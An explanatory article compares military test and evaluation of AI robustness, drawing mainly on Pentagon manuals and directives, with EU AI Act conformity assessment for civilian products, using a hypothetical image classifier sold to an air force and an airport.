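# How robustness certification of AI differs between defense and civilian procurement

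## What certification, testing and robustness mean

An AI system's robustness is how well it maintains its performance when inputs or conditions differ, by chance or by attack, from those its developers built and tested it on. Armed forces and civilian authorities both want evidence of robustness before anyone relies on a system. Armed forces mostly gather that evidence themselves by testing the system for an intended mission, while civilian law mostly requires the maker to show before sale that the product meets published requirements. People often loosely call both processes "certification", though only part of each ends in a certificate.

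Suppose a company trains an image classifier, a program that labels the objects in camera pictures, and sells it to two buyers. An air force puts it on a reconnaissance drone to find military trucks and tanks. A civil airport operator connects it to its perimeter fence cameras to detect people and vehicles where they should not be.

*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, three engineers at Airbus Defence and Space, describes a hypothetical classifier and the requirements the air force might set for it. The classifier has to work over desert, forest, mountains, coast and city, in all four seasons, by day and by night, and withstand decoys that mimic real targets. Decoys appear in 10 percent of the training images and in 40 percent of the images reserved for testing robustness. A military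 buyer would then want to check the result for itself. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the rules for doing so at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). Testers there keep an independent test dataset that the developer never sees and that includes examples unlike the training data.

The airport operator will probably do much less. It may run a trial on its own cameras, but it has no test range or private collection of intruder pictures, so it will mostly ask the company for documents: a declaration that the product meets the legal requirements for its kind, the accompanying mark and, for some products, a certificate from an outside assessor. The airport wants these documents to check that the company had the right to sell the product, whereas the air force wants to know whether the classifier will work on its drone.

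### Robustness and its neighbours

The definition above treats robustness as a matter of degree, whereas the Pentagon's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets a minimum standard, under which a robust system avoids "unacceptably poor performance regardless of inputs or mission context". The guidebook also notes that engineers use the word in two technical senses. Some mean that small changes in the input make little difference to the output, and others mean that even the worst performance is still acceptable. A system can be robust in one sense but not the other. A classifier that answers "truck" to every picture is unaffected by small changes but useless. One that switches between "van" and "lorry" whenever a cloud passes, but never overlooks a vehicle, may be robust enough for an airport that only needs to know that something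 is on the grass.

A robustness requirement can apply to the trained model or to the whole system that contains it. A drone with a fragile classifier can still be robust if a monitor detects inputs the classifier can't handle reliably and switches control to a simpler, more dependable program. This arrangement, called runtime assurance, gives testers more to check, because the monitor and the switch can also fail.

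Accuracy is a narrower measure, the percentage of correct answers on a particular dataset. A system can score highly and still give terrible answers on inputs that the dataset lacks. With most machines, testers get round this by testing at selected points and assuming that performance changes smoothly in between. This assumption fails for many machine learning models because a very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output, which engineers call brittleness. According to the Pentagon's guidebook, testers who use standard test designs therefore tend to overestimate how predictable such a system is and miss its worst behavior. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, using different methods if necessary.

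Reliability traditionally means how long equipment works between failures under the conditions it was made for. Software does not wear out, and a learned model's errors do not occur at a steady rate, so the Pentagon has broadened the term. The glossary of its operational test manual defines reliable AI as giving consistent and accurate outputs, withstanding errors and recovering quickly from interruptions. This definition covers much of what others would call robustness. The glossary has no entry for robustness, although the word appears in the manual's instructions to testers.

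Safety concerns harm, and a system can need robustness without counting as safety-critical. The Airbus engineers' target classifier only informs a human operator, who makes the decisions. Their safety assessment therefore puts it at the lowest aviation assurance level, which is for functions with no safety effect. The classifier must still meet the decoy requirement, because being fooled can make the mission fail. The safety rating is open to doubt, though. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter on the US Air Force, gives the example of a mislabeled object that feeds into a targeting decision. Such an error could harm people near the object.

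Security concerns deliberate attacks. It overlaps with robustness when an attack tries to fool the model, and testers can miss such attacks. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people from the Pentagon's AI office, describes a penetration-testing team that looks only for familiar software vulnerabilities and a safety board that checks only a robot's mechanical parts. Neither group discovers that a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously. Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate requirements. It puts resilience to errors and faults under robustness, and resilience to attackers under cybersecurity. A European civilian document that reports on "robustness" may therefore leave out attacks, which a military reader would expect it to cover.

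How well a test predicts failures depends on the source of the disturbance. Some disturbances happen by chance, such as sensor noise or a cloud behind the target. Testers can estimate how often these occur, so a large enough test gives a useful failure rate. A shift in conditions is harder to test for. If a company trained a classifier on desert pictures and the air force uses it on a snowy front, the old frequencies no longer hold, and the failure rate measured in the desert gives little guidance about the snow. Deliberate attack is harder still, because the attacker looks for inputs that fail. An error that occurs once in a million random pictures may occur every time once an enemy has learned which paint pattern causes it. Deliberate attacks include decoys, infrared jamming, subtle changes to pixels, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data.

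### What each procedure ends in

Several procedures go by the name of testing or certification, and their end products differ.

| Procedure | What it settles | Who does it | What it ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Whether the system meets its specification | Developer or tester | A finding, usually one part of a larger file |
| Validation | Whether the specification and the system serve the intended use | Developer or tester, with users | A finding, likewise |
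| Developmental test | Where the faults are, and whether the system meets its specification | Maker and government test teams, during development | Results that lead to repairs or to operational test |
| Operational test | Whether typical users can do the mission with it in realistic conditions | A military test agency independent of the program | A report to the officials who decide on production or fielding |
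| Qualification | Whether the design meets the customer's requirements | Maker, with the customer reviewing | The customer's acceptance of the evidence |
| Certification | Whether the system meets a fixed set of rules | An authority with power over that subject | An approval |
| Conformity assessment | Whether a product meets the legal requirements for sale or use | Maker, sometimes with a notified body (an independent assessor that an EU member state designates) | A declaration of conformity and the CE mark, plus a certificate where a notified body takes part |

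Test and evaluation is the process by which a military buyer measures a system and judges whether it is fit for its mission. It includes developmental and operational testing. According to the National Academies, the US Air Force has traditionally sent a system that fails operational testing back to developmental testing, while one that passes can be fielded.

A test report has less legal force than an approval but usually contains more information. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Pentagon's general rules for operational testing, requires the report to give the test conditions, the data, the limitations of the test and recommendations for the decision at hand. A CE mark doesn't include these details. An official who reads in a test report that a classifier performed badly in snow can still buy it for use in a desert.

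Armed forces also use certification. The main certifications that a Pentagon program may need cover safety, cybersecurity, the ability to exchange data with other forces' systems, and matters specific to a platform or mission, such as airworthiness or the special review for autonomous weapons. Nearly all of these approvals draw on evidence about worst-case behavior, but a program can obtain every certificate it needs without anyone having certified its robustness as such.

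The Pentagon's instruction uses "verification" and "validation" in a narrower sense, applying them to models and simulations. Validation there means checking whether a simulator represents the real world well enough for its intended use, and accreditation is the official certification that its results are acceptable for that use. A report of "validated" tools may therefore mean that the simulator was validated, but not the classifier. Machine learning engineers use "validation" in a third sense. Their "validation dataset" is the data they use to tune a model during development, which is close to the opposite of an independent check.

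"Certified robustness", a phrase from machine learning papers, has nothing to do with authorities at all. It means a mathematical guarantee. For a classifier *f* and one particular picture *x*, a researcher proves that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *r*,

where ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *r* is called the certified radius. Some methods prove this only with high probability. Either way the proof covers that picture and that way of measuring size. It does not show that *f*(*x*) was the right label to begin with, and a snowfall or a coat of camouflage paint may well lie outside *r*. Such proofs belong to a family of techniques known as formal methods. In its guidebook the Pentagon accepts that they can sometimes put a bound on a trained model's worst errors, but it describes their application to machine learning as still largely a research area. A vendor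 who offers a "certifiably robust" classifier may be telling the truth and have no approval from anyone.

### Who bears the risk

The difference in paperwork reflects a difference in who takes the risk. The military buyer is also the user. It knows the mission, has some idea what happens without the system, and can decide that a flawed system is better than the alternative. If crews watching the drone's video miss half the trucks, a classifier that misses a third of them may be worth having. Kapusta and colleagues allow for this by defining assurance as sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks while it operates within its defined scope. They hold that no system is free of risk, so the test is whether the risk that remains after safeguards fits the operational requirements, the policy constraints and the buyer's tolerance for risk.

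In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) describes the question for military testing as whether one can prove that "this specific AI system, in this specific context" performs its task consistently with the law of armed conflict. Callahan works for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in such testing, so his enthusiasm for more of it should be discounted somewhat, but his description of the question agrees with the Pentagon's own rules.

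Civilian product law is designed for sales between strangers. The seller knows the product far better than the buyer does, and many of the people a failure would hurt are neither buyer nor seller. Passengers and baggage handlers at an airport, for example, did not choose the classifier and cannot inspect it. The law therefore places duties on the seller before the sale, in terms general enough to cover every buyer, and buyers can rely on the same assessment of the product. This gives the airport the benefit of work it could not have done itself, but the classifier may not have been tested with that airport's cameras or in its fog.

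The contrast between armed forces that accept risk and civilian makers that declare their products compliant is real but easy to overstate. An armed force accepts much of the risk on behalf of others, including its own soldiers, allied troops and civilians near the target. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires reviewers to verify, before formal development, that the design accounts for risk to non-targets. International law and internal policy protect these third parties, but this protection differs from a duty owed to them by the seller. Civilian buyers also have responsibilities. For example, an airport operator that ignores the instructions for its equipment is not excused by the maker's declaration.

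### Where EU law draws the line

In Europe the two regimes are also legally separate. *Article 2* of the AI Act excludes AI systems in so far as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy) justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that defense policy is subject to public international law. The exclusion remains after the amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 (date from A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

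Aviation has a similar split. De Cacqueray and colleagues explain that military and state aircraft fall outside the rules of EASA, the EU's civil aviation safety agency, and that each country regulates the airworthiness of its own. The separation is more legal than technical. The European Defence Agency's common criteria for military airworthiness draw on both civil and military standards. De Cacqueray and colleagues also found that a draft civil process for developing machine learning could be applied to both of their military examples, though wartime use might require faster updates than the process provides for.

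The exclusion is hardest to apply to a dual-use product, such as the classifier that the company sells to both buyers, because it depends on purpose and the technology may be identical. A separate version made only for air forces is outside the Act. If the company puts one product on the market for both buyers, the purpose is no longer exclusively military, and the company has to comply for that product. The air force may still use it as it likes. According to the end of the same recital, in the copy published by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, a system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military ones, with or without modification. Conversely, a military version later used at an airport loses the exclusion. An air force that buys a civilian product may therefore receive a complete conformity file, but the maker will have written it for a different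 use, quite possibly with no decoys in the test data.

The AI Act may apply only in part to the airport's fence cameras. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists product laws for particular sectors, including the rules on civil aviation security. Where a high-risk system belongs to a product under one of those laws, only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly, and the detailed requirements have to come through the sector's rules. Whether this is true of the cameras depends on their exact function. The Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force in any case, because the 2026 amendments postponed them by 12 or 16 months depending on the type of system, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

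National security is also harder to define than military use. Police who use the classifier to guard the terminal are doing public security work, which the Act covers, while an intelligence service using the same camera feed may fall outside it. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis on the academic blog Verfassungsblog, calls this distinction difficult to interpret and apply. It also argues that the exception conflicts with earlier EU case law, so a future ruling could narrow it.

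## How armed forces test AI before buying and fielding it

An air force that can't rely on a civilian conformity file has to test the classifier itself. In the United States, testing begins before anyone signs a contract and continues throughout the drone's service.

### The requirement, the plan and the contract

The air force first writes down what it needs. Needs shared by several services go through a joint process, which the Pentagon replaced with a new one in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, its acquisition university. Under DoD Instruction 5000.98, test planning starts alongside planning for the drone's purchase, early enough for testers to object to a requirement that nobody could measure.

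A requirement that a drone's image classifier "finds vehicles in all weather" is too vague to test properly. A better one would set a minimum recall (the share of real trucks that the classifier finds) and precision (the share of its truck reports that are correct) for falling snow. If the drone passes 100 trucks and the classifier reports 90, of which 72 really are trucks, its recall is 72 percent (72/100) and its precision is 80 percent (72/90). The Pentagon's guidebook on developmental testing of AI adds the condition that somebody must be able to run the tests. A snow requirement is therefore of little use if the test team has no pictures of trucks in snow and no way to get any.

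An integrated test team, which must include people who know AI and its data, drafts the test strategy. The team decides how much testing to do based on the risks to users and the mission, and identifies the evidence needed for each later decision about the program. Two offices at Pentagon headquarters oversee the programs they select. The research and engineering office approves the developmental testing plan for the largest programs and advises on the rest. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Secretary of Defense's main adviser on operational testing, reports on programs independently and must approve any departure from the AI rules.

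The contract also affects how much the testers can learn. They work with the program manager to secure contractual access to the training data, the model's architecture and trained parameters, and the company's training methods, in enough detail to check the company's results. If the air force signs a contract without this access, its testers can still test the classifier on pictures, but they may not know how closely those pictures resemble its training data. An airport operator buying the same product would rarely have the leverage to ask for any of this access.

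### Testing during development

The company and government test teams share the developmental testing. The guidebook gives several reasons besides brittleness why they can't test a machine learning model comprehensively. The model has a very large number of parameters, often with no clear meaning, and depends in complicated ways on its training data. Developers also revise it quickly, so a good result in March for one version of the classifier is weak evidence about the version the company delivers in May.

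The guidebook's main remedy is to involve testers from the beginning, so that their measurements can shape the model and the concept of employment (the plan for how crews will use the system). If the classifier mistakes long shadows for trucks when the sun is low, the company can retrain it, or the air force can decide not to rely on it around dawn and dusk. Both are easier before the design and crew training are settled.

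The guidebook is non-binding. It leaves out older AI that follows human-written rules, which it treats as "just software" that ordinary methods can test. A companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems with few or no human operators. The Pentagon's developmental test office names data, safety and design among the difficulties with these systems, and recommends evaluating them repeatedly as their abilities grow. Cybersecurity testing during development has had its own manual, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation*, since February 2026.

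### Four sets of data

DoD Manual 5000.101, which applies the general rules for operational testing to AI, divides a program's data into four sets.

| Dataset | Contents | Do developers see it? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Real data, synthetic data or both | Yes | Teaching the model, never judging its operational performance |
| Validation | Data from the same population as the training set | Yes | Checking how learning is going and tuning the model |
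| Test | Data that may come from the same population too | Yes, shared with testers | Measuring what the finished model can and can't do |
| Independent test | Operationally representative data, with no example from the other sets | No | Judging how the model copes with new and changing conditions |

Developers who can see the test pictures tend to adjust the model until it does well on them, even without meaning to cheat, so the score overstates how well the model will do on new data. An independent test set avoids this. Testers build it from existing material, such as defense planning scenarios, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. They include both examples that resemble the training data and out-of-distribution examples, which don't.

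The ban on shared examples still allows near-duplicates across the training and test data, such as neighboring frames of a drone video that show nearly the same truck. The manual's suggestions for judging whether a test is adequate partly address this problem. Testers can measure how much the test data differ from the training data and check whether combinations of features that occur in the field also occur in the test.

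The number of combinations grows quickly. The Airbus engineers' hypothetical classifier had to work over five kinds of terrain, in four seasons, by day and night, with or without decoys, which makes 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 80 combinations. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual suggests, reduces the number to test by covering all interactions up to a chosen size. Covering every pair of conditions, such as winter with decoys or the coast at night, takes 20 well-chosen combinations, which is the minimum because terrain and season alone make 20 pairs. These tests could still miss a fault that appears only in the mountains, in winter and at night, and each of the 20 combinations needs enough pictures to give a useful failure rate.

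The manual specifies no minimum size for the independent set and no pass mark. The set is expected to grow over time, and each program chooses its own targets. The testers also have to think of the right conditions to include. If nobody expects the drone to go north, the set may not include snow. The testers are not wholly separate from the program either. The program manager, who is responsible for delivering the drone, helps set up the "trusted agent" who looks after the test data, though the test agencies are also involved.

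### From the model to the crew

Testers can examine the model by itself before it goes into the drone. Training the same model twice on the same data can produce two different classifiers, so testers have to account for randomness in training. They can also track how stable the model's performance is, including under attack. The manual makes these stand-alone tests optional but requires testing the model inside the complete system.

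A drone's onboard computer may need a compressed version of an AI model, which may behave differently from the version that did well in the laboratory. A drone may also carry several models that are each acceptable alone but unreliable in combination. Testers therefore have to examine the models' combined results and the consequences of an error. To test rare or dangerous conditions, they can link real equipment with people in simulators and computer-generated forces, once they have validated the simulation.

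Testers also examine whether operators can predict and interpret what the classifier does, including when the drone leaves its operating envelope (the range of conditions it is meant for), and whether they notice unexpected behavior in time to prevent harm. They measure operators' response times and workload as well. Operators can make the overall result better or worse. A classifier that fails in fog does limited damage if operators recognize the failure and ignore its labels, while a more accurate one could do more damage if they have stopped checking.

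The test strategy must also include model cards and data cards. A model card describes the model's intended uses, its limitations and its measured performance in various conditions. A data card explains where the data came from and how people collected and labeled them. An airport operator might receive similar documents from the company, but the air force's testers are better able to check them if the contract gave them access to the model and the data.

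### Operational test and the four verdicts

Before operational testing begins, the service must certify in a readiness review that the program is ready. The operational test agency then has trained operators fly a drone representative of those that will enter service, in scenarios taken from real mission plans. DoD Instruction 5000.98 calls for testing under the full range of natural and man-made conditions, including extremes relevant to the mission, and against the threats the drone is likely to meet during its life. The agency may reuse earlier test results, but it first has to check that later changes to the hardware or software haven't made them unreliable. This check could rule out much of the earlier evidence for a classifier that the company keeps retraining.

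The testing leads to as many as four verdicts:

- **Operational effectiveness** is whether typical users can accomplish the mission with the system in the conditions expected.
- **Operational suitability** is whether a unit can keep the system in use, given its reliability, maintenance, safety and demands on the crew.
- **Survivability** is whether the system can avoid or withstand hostile action and still do its job.
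- **Lethality** is whether a weapon does enough damage to its target, so it would not apply to an unarmed reconnaissance drone.

Live fire testing, which for AI includes attacks on the model and its data, supplies evidence on survivability and lethality.

The manual treats robustness against adversarial inputs, like accuracy, precision and recall, as something testers measure in a model before reaching a verdict on the system. "Robust" is not itself one of the listed verdicts. This makes sense for a buyer with a mission, because a classifier that copes with every disturbance but takes ten minutes per picture is useless to a crew following a moving convoy, while a fragile one may be good enough if the crew can spot its mistakes. A finding of "operationally effective" therefore does not mean that the system is robust in general.

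The manual also has testers consider the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which say that a system should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the office charged in 2022 with overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. That office doesn't run the operational tests, so the shortage is better evidence of how well the Pentagon can supervise its AI policy than of the quality of any particular test.

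The reports then go to the milestone decision authority, the official who considers the test results when weighing the program's risks and decides whether it moves to its next stage. For some programs, this is the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

### Retesting after fielding

A fielded classifier can become less accurate even though nobody has changed it, for example when the enemy repaints its trucks or the war moves to another region. The manual therefore extends testing beyond fielding. Test agencies must make it possible to detect data drift, a growing difference between the data the classifier receives and the data it was trained on. They also support automatic alerts and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

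There is no standard list of events that require a retest. Each program manager has to write retest criteria into the plan for maintaining the system, and the test strategy has to name the measures that testers will check again as the system and the threat change. The manual's examples of such changes are new sensors, new data and new data feeds. Managers can fit the criteria to the mission, but one short of time or money could presumably set them too loosely.

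The Pentagon had not changed the manual by July 2026, judging by *DoW Issuances*, its official list of manuals. The December 2024 rules therefore still apply. They focus on supervised learning (training on labeled examples) and explicitly exclude generative AI.

### Extra rules for autonomous weapons

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, excludes mines, unguided munitions and autonomous systems that are not weapons, such as an unarmed reconnaissance drone. The directive would apply if the air force put the drone's classifier in a munition that, once activated, could select and attack targets without further human intervention.

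The directive requires rigorous verification and validation of the munition's hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. It also requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The testing requirement was softened in 2023. Scharre (2023), in an annotated copy of the directive, notes that the measures must now "provide sufficient confidence" in the weapon, whereas the earlier version required them to "ensure" the result. The new wording is arguably more realistic, because no finite test can ensure how a learned model will behave. It also leaves reviewers to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

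Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before the second approval, testing must have shown appropriate performance and reliability under realistic conditions, according to the Pentagon's announcement of the directive. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier review. This wording, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, is more definite about when to reassess a system than anything in the test manual. Someone still has to judge whether a retrained classifier is different enough to require new approvals.

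Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no program met the criteria or those that did had received waivers, which the deputy secretary can grant for urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons after the 2023 update. A law summarized by AGORA now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defense committees of any waiver within 30 days, and to explain the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last.

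On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The 2023 version was still in force that summer, but the deadline was 3 September, so anyone relying on its wording may need to check for a replacement. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the danger a rapid rewrite posed to American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding or compressed testing.

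The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting the review into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defense bill from June that would require the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds, to check that weapons are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". The directive already uses similar language, so robustness is at least a stated requirement for autonomous weapons, though without a numerical threshold. The bill would also create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could show testers what their datasets had left out. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

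### Britain, Europe and NATO

The main British document is Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules for dependable AI. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, summarizes the November 2024 version's standard for human control as "appropriate human oversight". Like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", this phrase depends heavily on context. A tester would have to turn it into something measurable, such as how often an operator stops a wrong attack in time.

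NATO adopted principles for responsible use of AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. Its reliability principle closely resembles the Pentagon's, but it promises testing of an AI system's safety, security and robustness, whereas the Pentagon's promises testing of safety, security and effectiveness within the system's defined uses. This difference may not matter much in practice, because the allies still test most of their own equipment under national rules.

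The European Defence Agency, through which EU governments cooperate on military equipment, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defense in 2025. The agency can encourage common methods, but a white paper doesn't bind defense ministries, and each country still decides what its own forces may field.

### What American and Chinese experts agreed

After nearly two years of unofficial discussion, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on 22 practices for testing and evaluating military AI. The think tank CNAS summarized them in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024).

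Fifteen of the practices concern how to test, and much of this advice matches the Pentagon's. Testers should set their requirements at the start of design and test under conditions as close as possible to those of deployment. They should choose methods that suit how well people can understand the system, measure it against clear indicators, and test its parts, the whole and the human operators together. Plans should explain how testers will validate their simulations, especially where an enemy is likely to deceive the AI, and how they will report the results. The experts also want tests of unusual cases and fallback modes, careful data management, and checks that a fielded system still meets its goals. Before a system moves to a new setting, its users should look for new hazards and deal with them.

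Some of the fifteen go further than the Pentagon's test manual. One calls for special attention to large language models, which the manual excludes. Another calls for testers to identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, particularly in strategic command and control, and work out how to prevent them. Tests should also produce the evidence lawyers need to judge whether a weapon can comply with international humanitarian law.

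The other seven practices are for governments. The experts suggest that governments draw on civilian standards, share lessons with other countries, publish parts of their test procedures, and set standards for investigating serious incidents. They also suggest considering what role the United Nations might play and whether some of the practices could become binding. Until governments have more experience, the experts recommend that they follow the precautionary principle, described as "caution, pause, and review". This advice is hard to reconcile with American policy in 2026. In its draft, the Senate committee includes safeguards but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

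Chinese experts accepted this detailed list, which suggests that test methods are easier to agree on than limits on the weapons themselves. Their acceptance is poor evidence of what China's armed forces do, because the participants in the dialogue were academics and former officials who could not commit any government, and many of the practices are only things for governments to "consider". Outsiders can examine the American rules in detail because the Pentagon publishes them. They would need a similarly detailed Chinese text to tell whether Chinese testers withhold data from developers, or which changes lead them to retest a system.

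## How civilian products with AI are assessed before sale

In the EU, makers of civilian products do most of the assessment themselves, and the AI Act sets the procedure for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act's requirements for these systems take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, so no company has yet had to complete the procedure.

### From classification to the CE mark

The provider (the company that sells the system under its own name) first works out whether the system is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. A system intended for a listed use is normally high-risk, even if it is only software. Lawyers often call such systems stand-alone. AI is also high-risk if one of the product laws in Annex I requires an outside body to assess a product, and the AI is that product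 or a safety component of it. AI in a lift or a medical scanner can fall into this group.

The airport's fence cameras may not be on the Annex III list. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure, but not airports, and detecting a person is different from identifying them. If the company also sold its classifier to an electricity supplier, which used it to cut the power at substations when a person came too close to live equipment, the classifier would probably be a safety component in the supply of electricity, and therefore high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, AI that only adds convenience or efficiency doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

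A provider can also conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider then has to document its reasons and register the system before the sale, and authorities can ask to see the documentation. The company would struggle to make this argument for a classifier that cuts the power.

The next step is risk management, which continues for as long as the system is in use. The company identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduces them until it judges the residual risk acceptable. It also has to test the classifier against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The company chooses the threshold, which for the substation might be detecting 99.5 percent of people within five meters of the equipment.

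The company also writes the intended purpose, and the rest of the assessment depends on it. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the intended purpose includes the conditions of use in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company that leaves heavy snow out of the intended purpose has less to test, but it must still consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. That might well include a Finnish supplier leaving the system on in heavy snow in January.

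The evidence goes into a technical file, which describes the system's design, data, measures of accuracy and robustness, and known limitations, and includes signed and dated test reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The EU AI Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system, but the developer may collect and keep these data itself. It has no equivalent of the Pentagon's rule that developers never see the independent test dataset.

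After the conformity assessment, the company signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance. It then adds the CE mark and registers the system, using a national register if the system is for critical infrastructure. The electricity supplier receives instructions but not the technical file. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the company tested for, and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower them.

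National market surveillance authorities mostly become involved after the sale. They can demand the file and the datasets, and order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The company has to monitor the classifier in use and report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The amended Act drops a planned compulsory template for the monitoring plan, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template.

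### What Article 15 leaves open

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings, and backup systems and fail-safe plans may be used to achieve this. Systems that keep learning after sale need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For cybersecurity, a system must be resilient against attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article itself sets no numerical thresholds.

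Suppose the company has two versions of the substation classifier. Version A detects 99 percent of people in clear weather and 85 percent in fog, while version B detects 97 percent and 94 percent. If there is fog 5 percent of the time, and people approach equally often in all weathers, their overall detection rates are:

A: 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 85 = 98.3 percent

B: 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 94 = 96.9 percent (rounded)

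Version A is more accurate overall, and version B is more robust to fog. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't establish which version is better or whether either is good enough. It also doesn't specify whether to test for fog rather than dirt on the lens or a worker in an unusual reflective suit.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness has no meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable, against which disturbances and in what environment. These choices depend on the use, the data and the model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis by Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), addresses the same problem by examining how the law's terms differ from those of machine learning research. Engineers give "robustness" technical meanings that the Act's article neither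 adopts nor rejects.

Leaving out a specific failure rate is defensible, because the same article covers software that grades exams and software that protects electricity workers, and no single rate would suit both. Since the 1980s, EU product law has set general requirements in legislation and left the technical detail to standards, which experts can revise more easily. This approach depends on the standards existing, because without them each provider has to justify its own interpretation of "appropriate", which an authority or a court may later reject.

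### Internal control or a notified body

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment. The two basic routes are internal control by the provider and assessment by a notified body, and which is available depends on the type of system.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as the substation classifier or recruitment software | The provider, by internal control |
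| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as remote face identification | The provider may choose internal control if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, with the AI Act's requirements added |
| Products under Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft, cars and, since the 2026 amendments, machinery | Whoever assesses the product under the sector's rules, which are to take in the AI Act's requirements |

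Under internal control, the company checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its own technical file, and verifies that it designed and monitors the classifier as the file describes. Nobody outside the company has to look at the evidence before the sale. Most uses in Annex III follow this procedure, including decisions about jobs, education and credit. The amending regulation confirms that biometric systems are currently the only ones on the list that may need a notified body.

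A notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical file. It can access the training, validation and test data when necessary, and can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also access the trained model and its parameters, but only after exhausting other reasonable means of checking. These powers are closer to a military tester's than people usually assume, but the notified body judges the product against the Act, not against one buyer's mission.

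Some product laws in Section A let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards, and the amended Article 43 keeps this option for products with high-risk AI. The manufacturer can use it only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system, including robustness. Without a robustness standard, a manufacturer could therefore need a notified body even when its product law would otherwise let it assess itself. Providers of biometric systems face the same problem.

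There may also be too few notified bodies. The European Union therefore lets bodies already approved under the Section A product laws assess AI as well, provided that the authorities have checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### The standards that should fill the gap

A harmonised standard turns the Act's general terms into requirements engineers can follow. The European Commission asks the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to write it, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, produces a draft. National standards bodies then comment and vote in a public enquiry. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and, if the standard accurately reflects the Act, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal.

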